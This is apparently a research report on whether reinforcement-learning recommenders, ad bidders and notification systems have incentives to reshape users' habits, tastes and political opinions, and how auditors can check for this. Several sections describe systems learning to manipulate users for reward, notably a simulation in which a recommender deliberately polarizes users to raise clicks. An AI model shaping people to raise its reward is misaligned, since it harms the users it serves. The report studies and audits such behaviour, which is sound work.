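Xu and colleagues state explicitly that a good policy gains conversions partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". A user might reach such a state by discovering useful products or by becoming a more impulsive shopper, and the reward counts the resulting purchases equally.

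The user model assumes that ads do not affect people's interests outside the ad system. The incentive remains despite this assumption, because training uses each person's actual state at their next visit. If ads do change those interests, the system can learn from that change.

The learning method limits how much the system can plan, because it estimates what will happen if a person sees one ad and the old auction then chooses all the later ones. It therefore cannot work out a series of ads that gradually changes someone. However, Meta retrained the model every 12 hours on recent data. If that data included people who had seen ads chosen by the new ranking, each round of training could build on the changes made by the last.

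The design accounts for lost users. When somebody has been away for 15 days, training treats their future conversions as zero, so an ad that drives people away gets a lower value. But the design doesn't separate conversions an ad caused from those it is only credited with. A purchase counts only if the person saw the matching ad, so purchases that would have happened anyway don't cancel out, whereas such visits do in LinkedIn's 2022 notification system. This creates an incentive to advertise whatever somebody was already about to buy.

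In a six-week test with about 40 million people in each group, conversions rose by between 4% and 10% while the number of ads shown stayed about the same. This large gain may not come from accounting for later effects. The old ranking gave more weight to conversions with high bids, whereas Q counts every conversion as 1, including immediate ones, so the new ranking would favor frequent conversions with low bids even with a discount factor of 0. Testing that version would show how much the later effects contribute.

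### Whose interest does the bidder serve?

Korenkevych and colleagues point out that the platform owns these bidders, but the bidders spend the advertisers' money. The platform also runs the auction and collects the payments. Advertisers want to pay less for the same result, while the platform earns more when they pay more.

The two interests often overlap, since advertisers who get good results tend to come back. Kuaishou's engineers say a platform's bidder should raise the platform's total revenue as well as advertisers' conversions. In a 13-day live test of the bidder described in *PlatformBid*, advertisers spent 0.30% more and a measure of conversions called "target cost" rose by 0.68%. If that measure is proportional to conversions, advertisers paid about 0.4% less per conversion, so both sides gained. Kuaishou has since deployed the bidder on all its live-streaming ads.

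The platform's and the advertiser's interests conflict when the advertiser would prefer not to spend. Pinterest's bidder earns reward for using up the budget, which also brings in revenue for Pinterest. Credited conversions create a similar conflict, because a platform that reports many of them looks like a good place to spend more, even if most of the buyers would have bought anyway. These conflicts can arise without anyone trying to cheat the advertiser, because engineers can choose a convenient measure of success without noticing whom it favors.

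A platform could also use what advertisers reveal about their bids. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) models an auctioneer that announces its rules and may then change them, for example by raising reserve prices after seeing the bids. In this model, an advertiser who expects such changes makes more profit by giving the automatic bidder a target cost per conversion than by using the classic format of stating what an additional conversion is worth. Under mild conditions, the platform's revenue is higher too. Distrust can therefore be a reason to use automatic bidding, so the popularity of automatic bidding is weak evidence that advertisers trust the platform.

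Advertisers also know less than the platform about the people they pay to reach. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes a model that compares this situation with one in which advertisers have the same data and bid for themselves. In the model, automatic bidding makes the market outside the platform less efficient and leaves consumers there worse off. An advertiser can run an experiment to measure how many conversions its ads caused, but it usually cannot tell whether a change to the bidder helped its campaign or mainly raised the platform's revenue.

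### Graded findings

| System | Finding | Grade | Assumption or missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bidders | They have little to gain by shaping users | Derived | The published states, actions and rewards are complete |
| Meta bidder | Unspent budget is worth nothing once the campaign ends | Derived | The published reward is complete |
| Meta bidder | Training favors conversions early in a campaign | Derived | The existing formula leaves room to spend earlier |
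| Pinterest bidder | Spending matters more and cost matters less near the deadline | Stated | The size of the cost weight is undetermined |
| Alibaba planner | A good last day can outweigh several poor days before it | Derived | The discount factor is close to 1 |
| Meta bidder | Purchases that would have happened anyway earn full reward | Derived | The value of a conversion is not already adjusted for this |
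| Meta bidder | The bidder drains rivals' budgets to lower later prices | Undetermined | Records of rivals' budgets and prices after random changes in bids |
| Pinterest ranking | Changing a user's later behavior earns nothing | Derived | None for the training reward; live tests could still select for it |
| Pinterest ranking | Reserve prices are higher for people who have often converted | Stated | The reason is undetermined |
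| Meta long-term ranking | Making people more likely to convert later raises reward | Stated | None |
| Meta long-term ranking | Looking ahead caused the rise in conversions | Undetermined | A live test of the same system with a discount factor of 0 |
| Kuaishou bidder | The builders want more platform revenue as well as more conversions | Stated | How they trade one against the other is undetermined |

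## Checking whether a stated safeguard removes the incentive

Platforms limit these systems with penalties, caps and metrics that engineers monitor. To test such a safeguard, an auditor re-examines the path from the system's decision, through a variable such as the user's habit of checking the app, to the reward. Some safeguards cut this path, so changing the habit no longer increases the reward, and a diagram is enough to confirm this. Others leave the path in place but reduce the gain, so the auditor has to calculate whether changing the habit still increases the reward overall. If the safeguard is only a metric that engineers monitor, its effect depends on what they measure and what they do when the metric gets worse.

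### Penalties, caps and logged behavior

A volume penalty lowers the gain from sending a notification. In the earlier habit example, the penalty is 0.10 per notification. To remove the incentive to send, it would have to exceed about 0.145 at a discount factor of 0.9 per day, or 0.232 at 0.99. But a penalty of 0.145 would also block a notification that raises today's chance of a visit by 0.12 only because its news is useful.

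How engineers set the penalty also matters. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, LinkedIn's engineers can get initial reward weights from past experiments and from analyses of how each metric affects long-term goals. If those goals include lasting engagement, notifications that build habits would look valuable, which would favor a lower penalty.

A hard cap limits the total gain, but the incentive remains as long as the system can send anything. LinkedIn's 2025 system can send each person at most one notification per evaluation cycle, but LinkedIn does not disclose the cycle's length. An auditor should also check that something outside the model enforces the limit. Ocejo and colleagues give the network a list of permitted actions as an input, which should make other actions unlikely but does not by itself make them impossible. A limit can also weaken if the system learns from what the limit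 allows and blocks, as Douyin's planner learns from its filter.

Methods that keep a policy close to logged behavior, such as conservative Q-learning, lower only the estimated gain from actions that are rare in the logs. The logs can also drift, because each new system may learn from the previous one's decisions. If each new system sent 5% more notifications than the last to people who form habits easily, those notifications would rise 63% over ten systems, even though no single system moved far from its logs.

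### Guardrails and surveys

A guardrail metric measures an outcome but does not change the training reward. It acts on the outer loop, because engineers can use it to decide not to launch a harmful version.

LinkedIn used click rate as the guardrail for its 2025 system. The first version of the decision transformer raised sessions by 0.51% but lowered the click rate by 0.66%. Letting the model learn its own target returns then raised the click rate by 0.43%. Ocejo and colleagues report no significant change in click rate for the full system, but the two changes add up to a fall of about 0.2%. A one-week test may not detect a change that small. Click rate is also a weak check on habits, because someone who gets used to opening the app unprompted may click on notifications as often as before.

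Adding survey answers to the reward can lower the gain from visits that people regret. It also creates a new path to reward, because the system's decisions can change a person's judgment and therefore their rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does not study platform surveys, but it shows why the timing of a rating matters. In its example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first conspiracy item at −100, but it changes his views, and he then rates each further item at +100. If the system adds up ratings as Bob gives them, the total becomes positive at the third item (−100 + 100 + 100). If Bob rates everything at the end, the total is positive from the first item, because his views have already changed.

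### Predicted rewards

Judging recommendations by what a person wanted beforehand would avoid this problem. Everitt and colleagues propose doing this for clicks by training a separate model to predict whether the person would click on a post, then rewarding the recommender for the predicted click instead of the actual one. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the person's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts that suit the person's original interests.

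Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the prediction must be for the original user, without the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

LinkedIn's 2022 reward also uses predicted clicks, but for a different reason. A prediction is less noisy than an observed click, and LinkedIn already had a mature model for making one. That model estimates

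E[click | current state, current action]

Past decisions can affect parts of that state, such as the number of recent notifications.

For the notification under consideration, this causes no problem, because the system observes the state before it decides. But the system also adds up predicted clicks on later notifications, and today's decision can change the state behind those predictions:

```
Prediction for the original user

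  original preferences ---+
                          +--> predicted click --> reward
  later notification -----+

  today's notification --> trust --> actual clicks   (no reward)

Prediction from the current state

  today's notification --> trust --> later state ---+

+--> predicted click --> reward
  later notification -------------------------------+
```

Suppose a person initially has a 4% chance of clicking on each notification, and a month of enticing notifications raises the model's prediction to 6%. Over the next 100 notifications, ignoring discounting, this increase adds two predicted clicks to the reward. It adds none if the reward is calculated from predictions for the user as they were before that month.

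Using the current state narrows the path, because a change in the person can increase predicted clicks only if it affects the model's inputs. The finding that the path remains is therefore derived, and it assumes that at least one input responds to such changes.

LinkedIn's reward also counts observed visits, which provide a more direct path. The predicted visits that engineers tried instead used the current state too.

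It is difficult to make predictions for users as they were before a platform influenced them if that influence has lasted for years. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on preference shifts, propose a network that infers someone's initial preferences from later choices. But the platform may have influenced the person before the logs begin, and nobody can observe what the person would have preferred without that influence.

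Freezing someone's preferences has its own drawback. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when engineers train the model, the reward favors maintaining those beliefs, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this "reward lock-in".

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea of a frozen prediction into a general method. It applies to variables they call *delicate*, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as political beliefs. The method has three steps:

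1. The designers decide which variables are delicate.
2. They estimate how those variables would develop under some default behavior.
3. They train the system as if the variables will develop that way whatever it does.

Ordinary training maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward, a is the action and Z_a is the way the delicate variables develop after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

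U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is the default action. The action keeps all its effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate variables.

In the habit example, sending is worth +0.045 under ordinary training at γ = 0.9. If habit is the delicate variable and the default is to drop the notification, sending is worth −0.05 at every discount factor, because the path through habit is cut.

The default can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how the variables usually change, or from holding them at their current values. With the last option, the designers can avoid lock-in by updating the values before each decision. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach an ice cream faster by pushing someone off a path into a river. Under the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way around. But if the person has already fallen in for some other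 reason, it takes the short path.

They also tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommenders to build loyalty. All three kinds of default slowed the change in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. (Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the end.)

Even a completely random recommender changed users' interests somewhat, so removing an incentive doesn't remove the influence. The method makes a system safe only if influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to prove.

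The method is also hard to check from outside. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot establish the path-specific effect, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions about users. In the news simulation, the researchers corrected the score that decided which recommenders survived. If a platform instead corrects only the training reward and then picks versions by actual visits, that selection can still favor versions that change people.

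### Penalizing preference shifts

The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues keeps the reward for engagement but adds a cost for changing people. From logs of what people saw and chose, they train a model of how preferences develop. They use it to simulate a new recommender's effects before anyone deploys it, and train the recommender to maximize

engagement now + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under "natural" preferences

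where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The last two terms measure how engaging the same items would be to someone with those preferences. "Natural" preferences are those the person would have developed with a random recommender. A system that shifts someone's tastes and then serves the new tastes scores well on the first term but poorly on the others.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who each made ten choices. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle, which moved toward whatever was likely to be more satisfying. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to a recommender. The three terms had equal weight.

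| Engagement measured under | Short horizon, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning drove users toward one region of the circle. The penalty kept them closer to their initial and natural preferences. The higher sum is weaker evidence, since the penalized system was trained to maximize it. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it cannot show how often real systems manipulate users or how much a real platform would lose by adding the penalty.

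The figures in the table assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained both kinds of system on the learned user model instead, the penalized one still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model's estimate of the unpenalized system's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true value. An auditor who saw only the platform's own estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the unpenalized one was.

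The penalty only lowers the gain from shifting tastes, whereas a path-specific objective is meant to remove it. Suppose a shift in tastes adds 1.0 to current engagement and subtracts 0.4 from each of the other two terms. The shift still raises the total by 0.2 if those two terms each have a weight of 1, but lowers it by 0.6 if they each have a weight of 2.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

Both methods compare what the system does with how people would otherwise have developed, and it is not clear that any such baseline is neutral. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes earlier work on a model in which people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. In that model, showing everyone the same randomly chosen content eventually splits the population into two opposing camps, so even a random recommender may not be neutral. Using people's initial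 preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but counts everything they learn as a deviation.

Some people also want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. Ashton and Franklin argue that welcome changes can be distinguished from unwelcome ones only by knowing such preferences about preferences, and that none of the remedies proposed by Everitt, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues takes these into account. A recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, but Ashton and Franklin concede that it might then try to change what the person wants to want.

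The baselines in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper are meant to mark out changes that seem reasonably safe. A system that departs from them should be investigated, though it may turn out to be harmless. Ignoring preference shifts isn't neutral, because it assigns them a penalty of zero. The 2024 paper adds that designers should be more cautious about influence where a baseline is especially hard to define.

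The objection bears more on whether the resulting system is good than on whether an incentive exists. A path-specific objective removes the incentive under any baseline that the system's own actions cannot affect, even an arbitrary one, but the baseline still determines which recommendations score well. The objection is more serious for the preference-shift penalty, because there the baseline also determines which changes are penalized.

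Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in 2024 and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one permits a system only if the person would prefer it to no system under every set of preferences they might end up with. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing.

### A second module against long sessions

A recommender can also include a module that works against overuse. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combines two bandits. One, the engagement module, earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The other earns +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use.

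The researchers tested the design on simulated users who act partly from habit and partly by planning ahead. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When most content was addictive, a recommender with two engagement modules drove most users into addictive behavior. Replacing one engagement module with the module that discourages long sessions reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform. The paired version, in which feedback to either module can update both, substantially reduced addiction and led to more balanced use, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

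Livella and colleagues say the paired version did not sacrifice engagement, but their short paper gives no figures for this. They also compared it only with a deliberately aggressive recommender, so the results do not show that it beats a simple time limit.

This design lowers the gain from long sessions but leaves the engagement module's incentive in place. It also does little about frequent short visits, which the simulation treats as compatible with balanced use. Kuaishou's RLUR and LinkedIn's notification systems reward that pattern, so a penalty on long sessions would not target the habit their rewards most encourage.

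### What a document must state

| Safeguard | Effect on the incentive | What an outsider needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume penalty | Lowers the gain | Its size relative to the other reward terms, and how engineers chose it |
| Hard cap | Lowers the total gain | The limit per person, and what enforces it outside the model |
| Staying close to logs | Lowers the estimated gain | The strength of the constraint, and which policy produced the logs |
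| Guardrail metric | Only watches the outcome | The threshold, the smallest change the test could detect, and what engineers do after a breach |
| Survey in the reward | Lowers some gains but opens a new path | The question, its timing, its weight, and who answers |
| Predicted reward | Cuts the path only if the system cannot influence later predictions | The predictor's inputs and training data, and any observed outcomes still in the reward |
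| Path-specific objective | Cuts the path through the chosen variables | The variables, the default behavior, the user model, and how the builders select versions |
| Preference-shift penalty | Lowers the gain | The baselines and weights, and tests of the user model on real behavior |
| Paired recommender | Lowers the gain from long sessions | What counts as a long session, and how much control each module has |

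## Judging whether a deployed system acts on the incentive

A system can have an incentive to change people without ever acting on it. An auditor can move from "possible" to "likely" by checking four conditions:

1. The logs contain enough varied actions to show the effect.
2. The effect arrives within the horizon.
3. The effect is large compared with the noise in people's behavior.
4. No easier source of reward dominates.

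They also apply to an outer loop, with competing versions in place of actions and test length in place of the horizon.

### What the conditions require

Logs often lack the sequences of actions that would change a user. Suppose users form a habit only after getting notifications ten days in a row, and the old system had a 10% chance of notifying such users on any given day. Only one ten-day stretch in ten billion would contain all ten notifications. Q-learning can piece the strategy together from shorter stretches, but only if the state reflects a partly formed habit.

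The best public evidence on timing is *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which records what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. It reports that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

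Discounting has a similar effect on a learner. If the influence of one day's recommendations on later visits halves each month, a learner with a daily discount factor of 0.5 counts about 4% of that influence. With a factor of 0.9 it counts 19%, and with 0.99 it counts 70%.

More data reduces random noise but not bias. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly varied how many ads people heard. Methods that estimated the long-term effect from ordinary usage data, without using the random assignment, were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. A system that learns from logs with few random decisions can make the same mistake, however many users it has.

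A learner can sometimes earn reward more easily through a trivial tactic. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between engagement on days 7 and 60, then raises day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days. A learner rewarded for day-7 engagement could do the same without building any habit in users. But an easier source of reward displaces a harder one only if the two require different actions; otherwise, the learner can exploit both.

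### A habit and an opinion compared

Two incentives illustrate the conditions. LinkedIn's 2022 notification system could gain by getting users into the habit of checking the app. Kuaishou's RLUR, which sets ranking weights for short videos, could gain by making users' political opinions more extreme, if people with extreme opinions watch more.

| Condition | Habit of checking LinkedIn | More extreme opinions on Kuaishou |
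|---|---|---|
| Varied actions | The action is to send or not, and some logged decisions were random | The system weights predicted responses, such as likes, and cannot select political content directly |
| Timing | Some extra visits could come within days, others only after months | Opinions probably change over weeks, while the effective horizon is 20 visits |
| Size compared with noise | The reward counts visits directly | An opinion earns reward only if it changes how much people watch or how soon they return |
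| Easier reward | Sending notifications at better times | Showing videos that people already like |

Habit is more plausible mainly because fewer steps separate the system's action from the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of recommendations makes opinions more extreme by a tenth of a *standard deviation*, the usual measure of how much people differ. If a full standard deviation would raise watch time by 2%, the month's recommendations would raise it by only 0.2%. A platform would welcome that gain, but the learning algorithm would have to attribute it to videos shown weeks earlier.

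Signs of a habit can also appear quickly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest users came back significantly sooner after longer sessions, at all nine session lengths the engineers tested, with differences on the scale of hours. This is a correlation, and keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, but it shows that a learner wouldn't have to wait months for data relevant to return visits.

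Like a causal diagram, the conditions don't establish whether the effect is positive or negative, so LinkedIn's system could learn from the same data to send fewer notifications.

### A simulation in which all the conditions hold

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to polarize people if doing so increased its reward. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999 per recommendation.

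Each user has three click probabilities, one for each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. The recommender's state is the number of recommendations and clicks so far for each source, and it doesn't observe the probabilities themselves.

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The researchers capped click probabilities at 75%, and nothing polarizes centrists.

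They trained one recommender by Q-learning on five users: two on the left, two on the right and a centrist. For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
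3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

Right-wing users got the mirror image, while centrists got recommendations that matched their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with simulated users who were not used in training.

This strategy needs only a little polarization to increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 recommendations remain, the strategy more than makes up for this loss once it raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to more than 41.5%, because the increase is permanent.

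The simulation satisfies the four conditions by design. The learner can try every action, the payoff comes within 30 steps, the effect is permanent, and there is little else to learn. The simulation shows what a learner does with an opportunity that researchers built in, as do the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated in 2020 and the preference model of Carroll and colleagues in 2022.

Research provides some support for a narrower polarizing effect than the one in the simulation. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which conservatives could become more extreme after a bot showed them opposing views. The simulation applies the effect to both sides and assumes that it increases clicks.

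A simpler recommender chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much total reward as the trained one, although its random phase would also have polarized users somewhat. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept converging on deliberate polarization even though a cruder policy did about as well. The similar reward is also a reason to doubt that a real system would act on the incentive, since noisy data could easily hide a small advantage.

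The researchers avoided the neural-network version of Q-learning used in industry because it might have settled on a good, safe policy even if polarizing users earned more reward. Deployed systems might also settle on such a policy. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on this work, states that it does not aim to prove that this kind of tampering with users is happening now.

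The paper also offers a useful test, under which a recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This separates acting on an incentive from merely influencing people. But the test is broad enough to include a notification system that learned to hold back notifications because people get annoyed.

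### Field evidence on habits

Several experiments suggest that using an app now makes people use it more later. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had a randomly chosen group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This caused a large, persistent drop in the group's Facebook use after the experiment. A weakened habit would explain the drop, but so would people learning that their lives were better without Facebook, since the break also raised their reported well-being.

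Evidence on notifications is less clear. The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* reports that people asked to install a news app and allow notifications said they used it more often than people asked to install it without notifications. The figures are self-reported, and they don't separate a habit from the immediate effect of being prompted.

In a Pinterest test that ran for more than a year, badges at first raised daily active users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A gain that lasts this long is relevant to any system rewarded for visits. But Pinterest was still showing the badges, so they could have been prompting each visit afresh, and the decline suggests that people partly learned to ignore them.

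In Facebook's year-long test, however, people who received fewer notifications eventually used Facebook more. Analytics at Meta attributes this to less disruption, which led people to open the app more on their own. The test kept only the more relevant notifications, so it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, but it weakens the assumption that more notifications build a stronger habit.

Long-running tests of feeds show similar reversals. Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that hold back low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

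Such reversals are probably rarer than the published examples suggest. Most workshop participants thought people report reversals because they are interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality or relevance of content, which notification and feed systems control.

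These results show that design changes can affect how often people come back over months. None of them measures compulsion or shows whether people would rather have stayed away.

### Field evidence on tastes and opinions

Feeds can change political opinions, at least on some platforms. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, then surveyed 4,965 people.

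| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06, not statistically significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

The first column covers about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the second about 3,800 who had been using the algorithm. People who switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, which may explain why their opinions didn't change back. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed react differently in other ways.

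This asymmetry makes an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election harder to interpret. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on participants' political attitudes, but they had already been exposed to the algorithm, so any earlier influence might have persisted.

The X experiment shows that the algorithmic feed shifted people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the system acted on an incentive to shift them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, and the algorithm favored conservative content and activists. A feed that ranks posts only by how engaging they are today could produce the same shift in opinion as a side effect.

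Researchers can also change attitudes on purpose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five re-ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarization, on 9,386 social media users. It found statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and time spent active. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers encouraged young adults to follow five video creators from August to December 2024. Participants spent around 10% more time on social media than a control group, but the political makeup of the other content they saw didn't change significantly.

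An experiment with chatbots suggests that slow, covert influence can have only a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

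Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The study tested a chatbot, while feeds show people far more content and can influence whom they follow. But the chatbot was designed to persuade, whereas a recommender would have to learn to persuade as a way to increase clicks or watch time.

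### A feed that learned from a sleep reminder

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) is the field study that comes closest to observing a deployed recommender learn in this way. It analyzes an experiment that began as a public-health campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. For about a week in 2022, the app boosted videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each person once they had been served one of the videos.

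The researchers followed 100,000 users from the group with the boost and 100,000 from the group without it. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had been showing some people too little celebrity content, so it had little data on how they would respond and no basis for changing its recommendations. The campaign supplied that data, and the feed then recommended more celebrity content. This case shows why varied actions are needed, because a small forced change exposed a source of engagement that could not be found in ordinary logs.

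On this account, however, the feed discovered tastes that people already had rather than learning to create new ones. A single clip of under 30 seconds is also unlikely to cause a lasting change in taste.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Only 18.5% of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the reported increases are averages over everyone assigned to the boost, the effect on people who saw a reminder only because of the boost would be about six times as large. Their total use would have risen by about 13%, which is a large increase for one short video to cause.

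### Tiny effects and a billion users

An effect that nobody would notice in one person can still be measurable across a whole platform. For a simple A/B test with n people in each group, the smallest average effect that it can reliably detect is about

4 / √n

standard deviations, where "reliably" means four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

| People in each group | Smallest effect reliably detected, in standard deviations |
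|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 |
| 12 million | 0.0012 |
| 500 million | 0.0002 |

Pinterest's test in *Save, Revisit, Retain* had 12 million people per group and measured increases of 0.95% to 1.42% in clicks on saved images that people came back to. At that scale, even the chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations might matter. If only a thirtieth of it carried over to visits, the result would be close to the smallest effect such a test can detect. Small effects on individuals are therefore not enough reason to dismiss an incentive, even when the effects are on opinions.

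The outer loop has many chances to select for such effects. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Versions that build habits could keep winning these tests without any engineer knowing why.

Learning to produce an effect is harder than detecting it in an A/B test, because the learner must work out which of its decisions produced the gain. Suppose 100 recommendations contribute equally to a change in somebody's behavior. Each has a hundredth of the total effect, so detecting it takes 10,000 times as many observations. Treating each recommendation as an observation, rather than each person, provides only 100 times as many. The learner may still have enough data, but a large user base doesn't guarantee it.

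None of these field experiments isolates a deployed system learning to change its users, which is a reason not to assume that systems act on these incentives. Luo and colleagues traced a change in a feed's recommendations, but their explanation involves tastes users already had. Twitter's notification policy and Meta's long-term ad ranking were both meant to gain from changes in people, but neither live test showed that such changes produced the gains.

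The lack of such a study is weak evidence that the behavior doesn't occur, since outsiders can rarely compare what a system learned with what it would have learned if people didn't change. It is reasonable to think a system like LinkedIn's is likely to learn to influence habits if its logs contain plenty of random decisions and its horizon is at least several weeks, although it might learn to protect people's trust by sending less. A system could also learn to influence opinions, since feeds can shift them, but there is little evidence that a production system has learned to do so for reward.

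## What design documents can prove and what further access is needed

LinkedIn has not published how many of its 2022 notification system's logged decisions were random, or how far into the future the system counts rewards. Both facts affect whether the system is likely to learn to influence users' habits, and an engineer at the company could probably look them up in an afternoon. Finding out whether the system has actually changed anybody's habits would be much harder and would take an experiment lasting months. An auditor should therefore request the least access that would settle each claim.

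| Claim | Example | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantities earn reward | LinkedIn's 2022 system earns reward for visits | The design document |
| Which safeguards the builders describe | Douyin's filter blocks requests for some minutes after a push | The design document |
| Whether a paper contradicts itself | Kuaishou's results for its viewer-creator system do not fit the method it names | The design document |
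| How much each reward term counts | How many visits make up for one more LinkedIn notification | A configuration file |
| How far ahead rewards count | What Facebook meant by "long term value" | A configuration file |
| What information the system receives | Whether Kuaishou's RLUR takes a person's habits into account when it predicts their next visit | A feature list |
| Whether the published version still runs | Twitter's 2022 notification policy | A change log |
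| What the system learned to do | Whether LinkedIn's policy sends more when the number on the app's icon is low | Logged decisions with their probabilities |
| Whether the system changes people | Whether notifications build a habit of checking the app | A randomized holdout |

Design documents are good evidence of what a system rewards, since builders have little reason to report a reward term that doesn't exist. They are weaker evidence about safeguards, because a description of a filter can show that engineers designed it without showing that it works.

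Close reading can also expose errors, such as the off-center intervals in Kuaishou's paper on its viewer-creator system. But the paper alone can't show whether the numbers or the description of the method is wrong.

### Settings, features and versions

A configuration file lists the settings for a training run, including the reward weights and the discount factor. In the earlier habit example, sending a notification was worthwhile only if the discount factor was above about 0.77 per day. With effects of that size, an auditor could tell whether the incentive is present by reading the discount factor in the configuration file.

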